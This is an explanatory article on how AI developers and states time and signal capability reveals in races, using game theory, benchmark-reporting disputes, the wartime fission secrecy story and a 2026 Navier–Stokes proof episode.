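# Strategic Timing of Capability Reveals in AI Races

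## What a capability reveal is

A capability reveal is an act that lets rivals learn what a state or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Examples include a missile test within range of the other side's radar, the release of a new chatbot, a paper with an unexpected result, and a decision not to deny a newspaper story about a capability. The opposite is concealment, or withholding information about a capability. Governments choose between the two when they build a secret weapon, and firms do when they compete for a patent. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now face this choice several times a year.

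Timing matters because rivals act on what they learn. A company that discovers a competitor has pulled ahead may spend heavily to catch up, skip safety tests to save time, or drop the product. Without a reveal, companies have to guess at their competitors' progress and can overestimate it.

### Forms and audiences

The forms of reveal differ mostly in how much a rival can check. Rivals can check the least when a developer only announces that it has a capability, perhaps with a few numbers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did this in its August 2026 risk report, which gave test scores for an unreleased system called Model 2 that rivals could not try. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights the system's score of 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, Claude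 Mythos Preview.

A demonstration is a performance before witnesses, such as a weapons test or a live session in which a model carries out a task. Witnesses learn that the system can work at least once, but not how often it fails. In a limited release, the developer lets chosen outsiders use the system. In a general release, anyone can use it, so rivals can probe it, measure it and try to imitate it. Even then, rivals may not learn everything they want to know. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models for METR, an independent evaluator, and reported that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

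A lab can publish a model's result for outsiders to check while keeping the model itself private. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. It came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so anyone could check the mathematics. OpenAI described the model behind the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its public model, but kept it inside the company, so rivals had to judge its strength from what it had produced.

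A safety warning also reveals capability, though less directly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies warnings that prove a danger exists without directly describing the sender's progress. Rivals still learn about that progress because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Real warnings usually combine several forms. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws, and restricted access to it.

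The last form is the tolerated leak, in which someone who could stop the news from getting out chooses not to. An accidental leak may influence rivals just as much, but nobody chose its timing, so there is no decision to explain. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart.

Some disclosures are required by law. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which evaluate the capabilities and risks of particular models. Rivals can read these documents too.

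A capability reveal usually has several audiences. Customers want to know whether to buy, and investors want to know whether the company is worth its price. Governments look for threats and for things to regulate. Defenders, the people who patch software or guard against attacks, need to know what to fix. A public statement to any of these groups also reaches competitors, and the details that would persuade an investor or help a defender are often the ones competitors most want.

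A developer can try to inform some audiences about a capability while withholding details from others. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," but they also kept that evidence from the public.

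### What a rival infers

METR saw private information that the public did not. Private information is what one party knows about its own progress but its rivals do not. AI companies have a great deal of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Outsiders could observe little of this before.

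The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. When applied to capability reveals, its central question is how a rival should revise its beliefs in response to what it hears.

In an invented example, a lab's rival believes there is a 30% chance that the lab is ahead. The rival also knows that labs that are ahead announce their progress 80% of the time, while labs that are not ahead make the same announcement 20% of the time, out of optimism or a wish to impress investors. The lab then makes an announcement.

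Imagine 1,000 such situations. In 300 of them the lab is ahead, and 240 of those 300 produce an announcement. In the other 700 the lab is not ahead, and 140 of those produce one too. That makes 380 announcements, of which 240 come from labs that really are ahead:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and economists call the process belief updating. The same rule applies when a lab stays silent. Of the 620 labs that announce nothing, only 60 are ahead, so a rival that hears nothing should lower its estimate of the chance that the lab is ahead from 30% to about 10%.

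The announcement raised the rival's estimate that the lab was ahead because labs that are ahead announce more often than labs that are not. If labs that were not ahead announced 60% of the time, the same announcement would raise the estimate only to 36%, and if both kinds of lab announced equally often, it would not raise the estimate at all. This is why rivals pay attention to costly signals, which are acts that would take a weaker party too much money or effort to copy.

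The example fixed the announcement rates at 80% and 20%, but real labs choose them with the rival's reaction in mind. Suppose the rival brings its next big training run forward whenever it thinks the lab is more likely than not to be ahead. After an announcement, it puts that chance at 63%, so it speeds up. Labs that are ahead start to announce less often to protect their lead, while the others have no such reason to change and keep announcing at the same rate. An announcement then becomes weaker evidence of a lead. Once leaders announce only about 47% of the time, each group makes 140 announcements, the rival's estimate after hearing one is exactly 50%, and speeding up leaves it no better or worse off.

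This kind of resting point is called an equilibrium. Each side does the best it can given what the other does, and each side's beliefs fit how the other actually behaves. In the example, the rival speeds up after some announcements and not others, just often enough that leaders have no reason to change their 47%. Ding finds similar equilibria for safety warnings, in which advanced labs withhold more often than the rest and the rival discounts what it hears. Real companies do not know each other's habits to the percentage point, so the numbers are not a forecast, but the calculation shows why a rival's reaction to reveals in turn affects who makes them.

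### Races and stable expectations

In a race, each side's speed and caution depend on how far along it believes the others are. Two companies that keep to fixed budgets and schedules whatever the other does are not racing in this sense, even if newspapers call it a race. The test is whether one side's plans would change if its beliefs about the other's progress changed but its money, staff and technology stayed the same.

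The Navier–Stokes proof comes fairly close to such a test. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones the same day. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars" and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too." But OpenAI also gives as a reason a jump in the performance of a model that had been in training since 28 August, so beliefs were not the only thing that had changed. Usually there is much less evidence. When one company releases a model and another follows within weeks, the dates are not enough to establish that the first release caused the second, because the second company may have set its date months before.

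A firm's beliefs can affect its caution as much as its speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Once the risk is high enough relative to the profit from going on, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops too. The paper's starting point was an exchange in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused as well. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In this model, each firm's decision to stop depends on what it believes its rival will do next, which a capability reveal may not settle.

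Rivals have stable expectations when their beliefs about each other are roughly accurate, roughly shared, and little changed by the next piece of news. Beliefs can be shared but inaccurate, as when everyone in the industry agrees on how the companies' public models rank but is wrong about who is ahead. This can happen because of deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and others being able to see it. An accurate belief can also be unstable. In the invented example, the rival's initial estimate of 30% might be right, but it would rise to 63% after an announcement and fall to 10% after silence.

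Stable expectations do not guarantee a slow race, either. Two labs that both know they are neck and neck may run flat out.

### Two claims about reveals

One claim is that reveals intensify racing. A reveal can show that a prize is within reach or that a rival is close, and either may be a reason to hurry. After the Navier–Stokes episode, Willison (2026) suggested in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first. Anthropic's redactions show the company acting on the same idea, though its fear could be mistaken.

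The other claim is that reveals calm a race by correcting exaggerated fears, which makes secrecy the dangerous policy. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a side that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A side that learns it is far behind may also give up the prize. Some reveals are openly meant to calm the race. In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, a record of how well its successive models predict text before any further training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist had published the equivalent curve a month earlier and proposed that labs use such measures to set common limits on their progress.

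In a summary of their model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe two opposing effects of public knowledge. Public knowledge can keep a developer from rushing out of a mistaken belief that it is behind. It can also show two developers that they are close, which tempts both to cut corners for a small edge. Which effect is stronger in their model depends mainly on decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning, and openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. The three also caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

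### Whether, when and under what description

A developer with a capability to reveal decides whether to let rivals know about it, when to do so, and how to describe it. People who argue about reveals often conflate these three choices.

OpenAI's handling of its proof shows how the three differ. The company could have kept the proof private or published it without mentioning the new model, but it disclosed both. Its agents reached the proof on 5 September, and the computer check was complete the next day. OpenAI then offered a joint release to Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the mathematicians whose work was behind the rumour, and published on 8 September. It presented the proof as progress in AI, though it could have presented it on the same day as a piece of mathematics. OpenAI wrote that it was important to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and that it did not intend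 to claim the prize.

Settling one choice leaves the others open. A law can require a system card but let the developer choose most of its wording. A company can commit to regular reports and still give its rivals outdated information. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that Mowshowitz thought would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

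The framing of a reveal can decide whether it works as the sender hopes. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, is about two competing labs that each hold private evidence of danger and must decide whether to share it. Sharing the evidence will not lead to joint action if the other lab suspects the sender of overstating the risk. A lab that dismisses a warning as salesmanship may still conclude that the sender's model is very good, and speed up.

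## What makes a reveal believable

In the invented example of the 1,000 situations, labs that were not ahead announced progress less often than the leaders, but the example did not explain why. Making the claim may hurt them more than it helps, they may be unable to make it, or they may have no reason to mislead. Economists explain these possibilities with theories of costly signals, verifiable evidence and cheap talk, respectively.

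### Costs that a weak lab will not pay

Every job applicant wants to seem able, and an employer often can't check until after hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a degree can identify the able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful, as long as degrees are easier for able people to get.

In an invented AI example of this, outsiders cannot tell a strong lab from a weak one, and being thought strong is worth 6 to either. An evaluator offers an open, independent test. Taking it costs the strong lab 2, mostly in staff time. It would cost the weak lab 10, because matching the strong lab's score would take much more computing and hand-tuning. The strong lab takes the test and gains 6 − 2 = 4, while the weak lab declines because it would net 6 − 10 = −4, so outsiders can tell them apart.

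The test would not separate the labs if it cost them both the same. Both would take it at a cost of 2, and neither would at a cost of 7. The prize also has to be worth more than 2 and less than 10, so raising the stakes can make the signal fail. If a government contract made a reputation for strength worth 12, the weak lab would gain 2 by matching the score, and the test would no longer separate them.

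Spence's example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone above a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, any cut-off between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers perfectly. Raising the cut-off within that range gives the employer no more information and costs the more productive workers more. Spence also noted that a signal can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, a mathematics test may separate labs by skill in mathematics without showing which is better at finding software flaws.

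Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea of costly signals to crises in which only the state itself knows how much it cares about the issue. A state sinks costs when it takes an action that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat, for which its citizens punish the leader only if the state backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

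A lab sinks costs when it pays for a large outside evaluation, since it cannot get the money back. It ties its hands when it announces a release date or publishes a danger threshold at which it promises to stop, because it would lose customers or reputation if it broke its word. Few acts are purely one or the other. Mobilising troops, for example, also makes victory more likely, and building a data centre both uses up money and improves the next model.

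*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal. Installment costs must be paid later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can partly recover them by following through. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If this holds for companies, which Quek did not test, a low-cost signal from an AI lab will persuade rivals only if the lab can recover some of the cost by following through.

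A sender can also commit to a signalling rule before it knows what it will have to report. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a state that does this. Because the rule gives the costly act its meaning, the act doesn't have to be costly enough to discourage imitators, and the state chooses the least costly one available. Under some conditions, not taking the costly act signals greater resolve. A lab could do something similar by committing to publish every result on a fixed set of tests, good or bad.

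### Evidence and talk

A lab can withhold verifiable evidence but cannot fake it, so the weak lab has nothing to show, whatever its costs. A lab without a proof of the Navier–Stokes result, for example, could not have published one that passed a computer check. Likewise, in Ding's model of safety warnings, a lab that has found no hazard cannot issue a warning, though a lab that has found one can keep quiet.

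Cheap talk is at the other extreme, since the sender gives up nothing to produce it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that it can still inform listeners, but only of the broad range in which the truth lies, and that it informs them better when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Suppose a lab's progress is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a rival wants to estimate it correctly. The lab wants the estimate to be 10 points too high, which would impress the rival without alarming it. The rival cannot trust an exact figure, because a lab at 40 would claim 50. But it can trust a lab that says only whether its progress is below or above 30. If the lab says "below", the rival's best guess is 15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the best guess is 65. A lab at exactly 30 wants the rival to guess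 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two answers. Labs below 30 prefer a guess of 15 and labs above 30 prefer 65, so neither has a reason to lie. If the lab wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, it could credibly name one of three ranges. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the rival should ignore what it says.

AI companies can make false claims about their capabilities, but most such claims carry a risk because outsiders may eventually expose them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender whose penalty for lying rises with the size of the lie. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates, but receivers expect this and discount the claims, so they are not systematically fooled. A sender who told the truth would seem weaker than it was, because receivers would discount that claim too. When the penalty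 is small, senders exaggerate more and the strongest ones make the same top claims, so receivers cannot tell them apart.

### From a remark to a proof

The least believable reveal is an executive's remark. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with a human's breadth of ability, had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to the AGI era. *OpenAI's latest AI, Astra, in fifth place?* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) compares these remarks with the model's score on an independent index, where it got 61 points, the same as its predecessor. Such remarks show only what the speaker wants the public to believe, and both men's companies profit from enthusiasm about AI. A remark carries more weight when it includes a date and a number, because others can then show that it was wrong.

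#### The company's own score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) finds that press releases and company blog posts have displaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to compare models, and that companies choose which benchmarks to highlight. A score that a company reports for its own model proves at most that some version of the model reached it under some settings.

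The scores in OpenAI's 3 September announcement of Astra kept changing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. In the first copy, from 2:23 pm, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2%. By 5:20 pm it was 2%, and by the next evening it was 4.2% again. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Astra's lead was about 10 points in the first copy and almost 20 three hours later.

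OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that its changes were meant to give the best estimate of the model's performance. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, raising two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark. The changes do not prove an attempt to mislead, but the 2% figure lasted about a day at most. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the model's system card did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders had little chance of working out which figure was right.

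Meta's benchmark results for Llama 4, released in 2025, are a clearer case of a claim that did not hold up. Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit". According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

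Such cases may be unusual. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the scores eight developers reported for their models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. This was true even of Llama 4 Maverick, from the disputed family, which had a reported score of 69.8% against Epoch's 67%. But Epoch's standard error was 2 to 3 points, so a reported score had to differ from its own by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. The comparison could easily have missed smaller exaggerations, and six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's. The results suggest that rivals can trust a company's score on an established test to within several points, which may not be precise enough to show who is ahead.

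Readers could judge scores more easily if they knew where each one came from. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each score as the developer's, a third party's or a joint effort, and marking whether anyone else has reported the same result.

#### Outside tests and public access

In an independent evaluation, the evaluator chooses the runs and settings instead of the developer. The result shows how the model performed under those conditions, which may not be the ones a rival cares about. ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, scored Astra twice on ARC-AGI-3. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness, the software and tools around a model, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Both scores are genuine, but a rival that saw only the higher one might overestimate the model itself, and a rival that saw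 only the lower one might underestimate what OpenAI's customers could do with it.

The test can also be poor, or the tester can have ties to the developer. When one index gave Astra the same score as its predecessor, critics blamed the index, not the model. In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which other models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that OpenAI's contract had kept Epoch, which built the benchmark, from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch had kept a separate set of problems hidden from OpenAI to check the results independently.

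Public access lets rivals test a model with their own questions, so the developer cannot pick only flattering ones. It shows what the released version can do, but that version may differ from the one the developer advertised. BusinessGhana reported in 2025 that o3's 25% score was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the public one.

The public version can also make a developer look weaker than it is. In June 2026 Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this confused independent testers. One of them, Vals AI, recorded a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% when it let the older model answer the blocked questions and 55.56% when it counted them as failures. The higher score included Opus 4.8's answers,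 and the lower one reflected the safeguards as much as Fable 5's knowledge of science.

#### Open weights and checked proofs

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets rivals run it on their own machines. They can then test it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot change their copies. Rivals still cannot tell what the model cost to train or whether the developer has a better one in reserve.

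Releasing open weights is also a costly signal, because it gives competitors something useful. Anton and Yao (2003), in *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, modelled a firm that decides how much to reveal about making a new product, knowing that a competitor can use the information if a court strikes down the patent. In their model, more capable firms reveal more, because a weaker firm would lose too much by revealing as much. The more capable firms also hold something back, and any firm that reveals everything it knows is one of the less capable. If AI developers behave the same way, a rival should take a strong open model as a sign of strength and assume that the developer has something better.

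A machine-checked proof is the most believable kind of reveal because the result of the check does not depend on the developer's honesty. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. After that, the reader can be misled only by inferring too much. The proof shows that the developer's system, perhaps with human help, reached one result, but not how many attempts failed, what the work cost, or how the system would do on a different problem.

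### Capability without intent

Rivals also want to know what a developer will do with a capability, which evidence of the capability rarely shows. In the example of the independent test, a cautious lab and an equally strong reckless one would both pay 2, gain 4 and pass. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) explains that general-purpose AI makes this problem worse because a state can cheaply adapt a civilian model for military use, so other states cannot easily infer its intentions from the models it builds.

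*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four kinds of cost to signals in AI policy. For example, it classes public commitments to test models as tying hands and testing facilities as sunk costs. It concludes that costly signals can promote stability but have limits, because not all signals are intentional and companies may see the costs differently from governments. It also recommends that policymakers consider how to reveal a capability and through which channels, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" it.

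CSET's example from industry was Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET read the delay as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. The delay is some evidence of that intent, because waiting meant giving up revenue. But a lab whose chatbot was not ready would also have waited, and outsiders could tell the difference only later, if at all. The comparison also caused a dispute inside OpenAI, because Helen Toner, one of the report's writers, sat on its board. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Sam Altman confronted her over it and allegedly tried to have her removed.

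In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered the same four kinds of cost and were less hopeful about some of them. They asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and concluded that sunk costs are poorly suited to this because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does.

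Suppose being trusted is worth 6 to a restrained state and 20 to an aggressive one. The aggressive state would match any payment up to 6, and only it would pay more, so paying up front cannot identify the restrained state. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word, but these costs would have to outweigh the gains from breaking it.

They also point out that intentions can change, because governments and the people in them change. If a system passed a test in March, its developer could still do at least that much in December, but the leaders who made a promise in March might have been replaced by then.

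## What rivals learn from silence and rumour

A lab's silence affects what its rivals believe. In the invented example of the 1,000 situations, silence cut the rival's estimate that the lab was ahead from 30% to about 10%, because labs that were ahead usually announced it. Economists have described a more extreme case, in which silence fully reveals what the silent party is withholding.

### The unravelling argument

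If a seller knows more about its product than buyers do and could prove at no cost that the product is good, but does not, buyers should assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this conclusion independently.

The same argument applies to an invented lab whose progress is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Only the lab knows its score, but it can prove it for free, and it wants its rival's estimate to be as high as possible. At first the rival assumes a silent lab has the average score, 5.5, so a lab at 6 or above does better by revealing. Once those labs reveal, only labs at 1 to 5 are still silent, and the rival, who can work this out, lowers its estimate for a silent lab to 3. Labs at 4 and 5 now gain by revealing, which lowers the estimate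 to 2. The lab at 3 then reveals, the estimate drops to 1.5, and the lab at 2 reveals as well. Only a lab at 1 has no reason to reveal, so the rival can infer its score from its silence.

Economists call this unravelling. The rounds don't have to happen one after another, because a rival who follows the reasoning will read silence as a 1 from the start. If the argument held for AI companies, laws that make them publish test results would add little, because the companies would publish them anyway.

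### Why silence hides more in a race

Hotz and Xiao, economists who study why firms disclose or withhold information about quality, point out that the argument holds only if disclosures can be verified and the cost of making them is negligible. Labs in a race often meet neither condition.

Revealing a capability can hurt a lab because it may help rivals build the same thing. Suppose a lab loses 2 points by revealing. It will then reveal only if its score is more than 2 points above the score the rival assumes for a silent lab. Labs at 8 and above reveal first, and the assumed score falls to 4. The lab at 7 follows, then the lab at 6, and the assumed score falls to 3. A lab at 5 stays silent, because revealing would leave it with 5 − 2 = 3, no better than silence. The rival can't tell apart the labs from 1 to 5, which all stay silent. If a lab lost 5 points by revealing, no lab would do it,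 and the rival would learn nothing from silence.

The argument also assumes that labs want to look strong. They usually do when the audience is customers or investors, but a leader may want to look weak to a rival that would speed up if it knew it was behind. If every lab wanted to look weak and could prove its exact score, the unravelling would run in reverse. The weakest labs would reveal their scores first, and only a lab with a score of 10 would stay silent.

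In practice, a lab cannot prove that it is weak, because a demonstration proves only that it can do at least that much. A lab whose best model scores 3 can show that model, but a lab whose best model scores 8 can show an old one that also scores 3. Weak labs have no reason to offer evidence that would convince nobody, so silence could come from a lab with any score.

Uncertainty about whether a lab has proof of its score also protects weak labs that want to look strong. Suppose half of all labs, whatever their scores, have no proof to show yet, perhaps because their tests are unfinished. A silent lab cannot show that it lacks proof, so the rival cannot tell whether it is hiding a low score. Labs at 5 and above that have proof will reveal it, while labs at 1 to 4 that have proof will stay silent. The rival then estimates a silent lab's score at about 4.6 instead of 1.

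### The missing papers on fission

Physicists unintentionally tested what silence reveals during the Second World War. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, and by February 1939 both the finding and the explanation were in print. Physicists everywhere could see that the next question was whether each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei. If it did, a chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

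Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, feared that Germany would build the bomb first. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to keep such results out of print. Within weeks, both Joliot's team and physicists at Columbia University, including Szilard, had detected the extra neutrons. Joliot's team published in March. Szilard persuaded his Columbia colleagues, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, to hold back their papers, and his ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that everyone do the same.

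Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. The Columbia group then went ahead with its papers, and on 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but more than enough for a chain reaction. Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. The French paper may not have prompted their letter, since they could have drawn on several months of published work. Szilard's plan needed every leading group to agree, because a single paper would have revealed to Germany what the others were holding back.

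A more modest scheme succeeded in 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send sensitive papers to a committee, which asked their authors to delay publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so scientists could stay silent without losing credit for being first. Papers on plutonium that reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 did not appear until 1946.

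The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and the *Physical Review* printed their report in July 1940. Flerov expected a response from abroad. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched the foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and found no response and almost nothing else about fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

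The unravelling argument would have led Flerov to the opposite conclusion, that the Americans had nothing to show. He was right because the Americans wanted to hide their progress, and because the silence stood out after so many groups had been publishing and then stopped all at once. His inference was still uncertain, because the war could also have caused the silence by pulling physicists away from nuclear research, and it had moved many of them to radar.

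The missing papers could show only that somebody was probably working on a uranium bomb. Soviet spies learned much more, and learned it earlier. In the autumn of 1941 the Soviet intelligence station in London obtained the conclusions of Britain's MAUD Committee, which had judged such a bomb feasible. By then Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British project, was also passing his own work to the Soviets. The spies supplied estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need and methods for separating the right isotope.

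The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Sergei Kaftanov, an official who oversaw wartime science, later credited Flerov's warnings with helping to win approval, but it is uncertain whether Stalin read the letter. Flerov's evidence had some value as a check on the stolen documents, which Soviet officials worried might be a deception. The documents helped the research far more. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, wrote in March 1943 that they let his scientists skip laborious stages of the work. Even so, the project did not get top priority until after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

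Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in the British atomic bomb project, later recalled looking for signs of a German project in the lists of university courses printed in a German physics journal. He found most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, which suggested, correctly, that Germany had no bomb project on a large scale. The lists were good evidence of weakness because the universities had published them for their students, not to persuade a foreign rival. The Americans still worried about a German bomb until Allied investigators captured documents in Strasbourg in late 1944.

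### The Navier–Stokes rumour

Flerov had to reason from an absence of news, while OpenAI in September 2026 had a rumour, much of which was wrong.

Behind it were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. They had spent most of a year studying how the equations of fluid motion can break down. They followed a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who apply an outside force to the fluid to drive its speed towards infinity. The force in the Madrid pair's solutions was too irregular to meet the terms of the Millennium Prize. On 15 August, with extensive help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Buckmaster and Alpöge produced such a breakdown with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. A computer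 check confirmed the proof a week later. They delayed publication because the models' text was almost unreadable and they wanted to write something other mathematicians could follow.

By 1 September, a rumour was circulating that Anthropic's models had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI heard it that day and put teams of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems, along with some problems it considered easier. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. This result, which was different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, persuaded OpenAI to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. The company gave groups different versions of the official question, some asking for a proof that solutions stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down, and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September,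 about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

At a press conference, OpenAI representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also under pressure by then. On 3 September, having heard that the rumour had reached OpenAI, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician there. He explained that the work was personal and that people were confused about which problem it solved, but he did not name the problem. OpenAI learned which problem it was only on 6 September, when it contacted the pair about a joint announcement, believing that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. They had solved Euler with a smooth force and had an unverified proof for an easier variant of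 Navier–Stokes.

The talks went badly, and the pair rushed out their results. Buckmaster posted them at 11:58 pm New York time on 7 September, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. He apologised for the writing, calling the Euler paper "AI slop". OpenAI announced its own proof the next morning, about 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

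#### The rumour and the model

The evidence for the rumour's influence goes beyond dates. OpenAI and Altman both acknowledged it, even though doing so makes the company look as if it was chasing a competitor. OpenAI's other reason, the sudden improvement of its new internal model, is more flattering to the company, but the proof itself is strong evidence that the model was unusually capable.

The rumour probably explains why OpenAI started when it did and why it chose the Millennium problems. Its success was probably due to the model, since a lab with a much weaker system could have heard the same rumour, spent the same money and found nothing. OpenAI would probably have tried its new model on famous problems soon anyway, because AI companies had been competing over mathematical results since the start of the summer. If so, the rumour sped up the attempt by perhaps days or weeks, though nobody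 outside OpenAI can know.

A vague rumour can set off a race more easily than an accurate report. The rumour that someone had solved a Millennium problem implied that the problem was within reach of current AI. The truth, a result about Euler, would have alarmed rivals less but helped them more, because it would have pointed to the method. Buckmaster's vague message of 3 September protected the method but did not correct the exaggerated belief.

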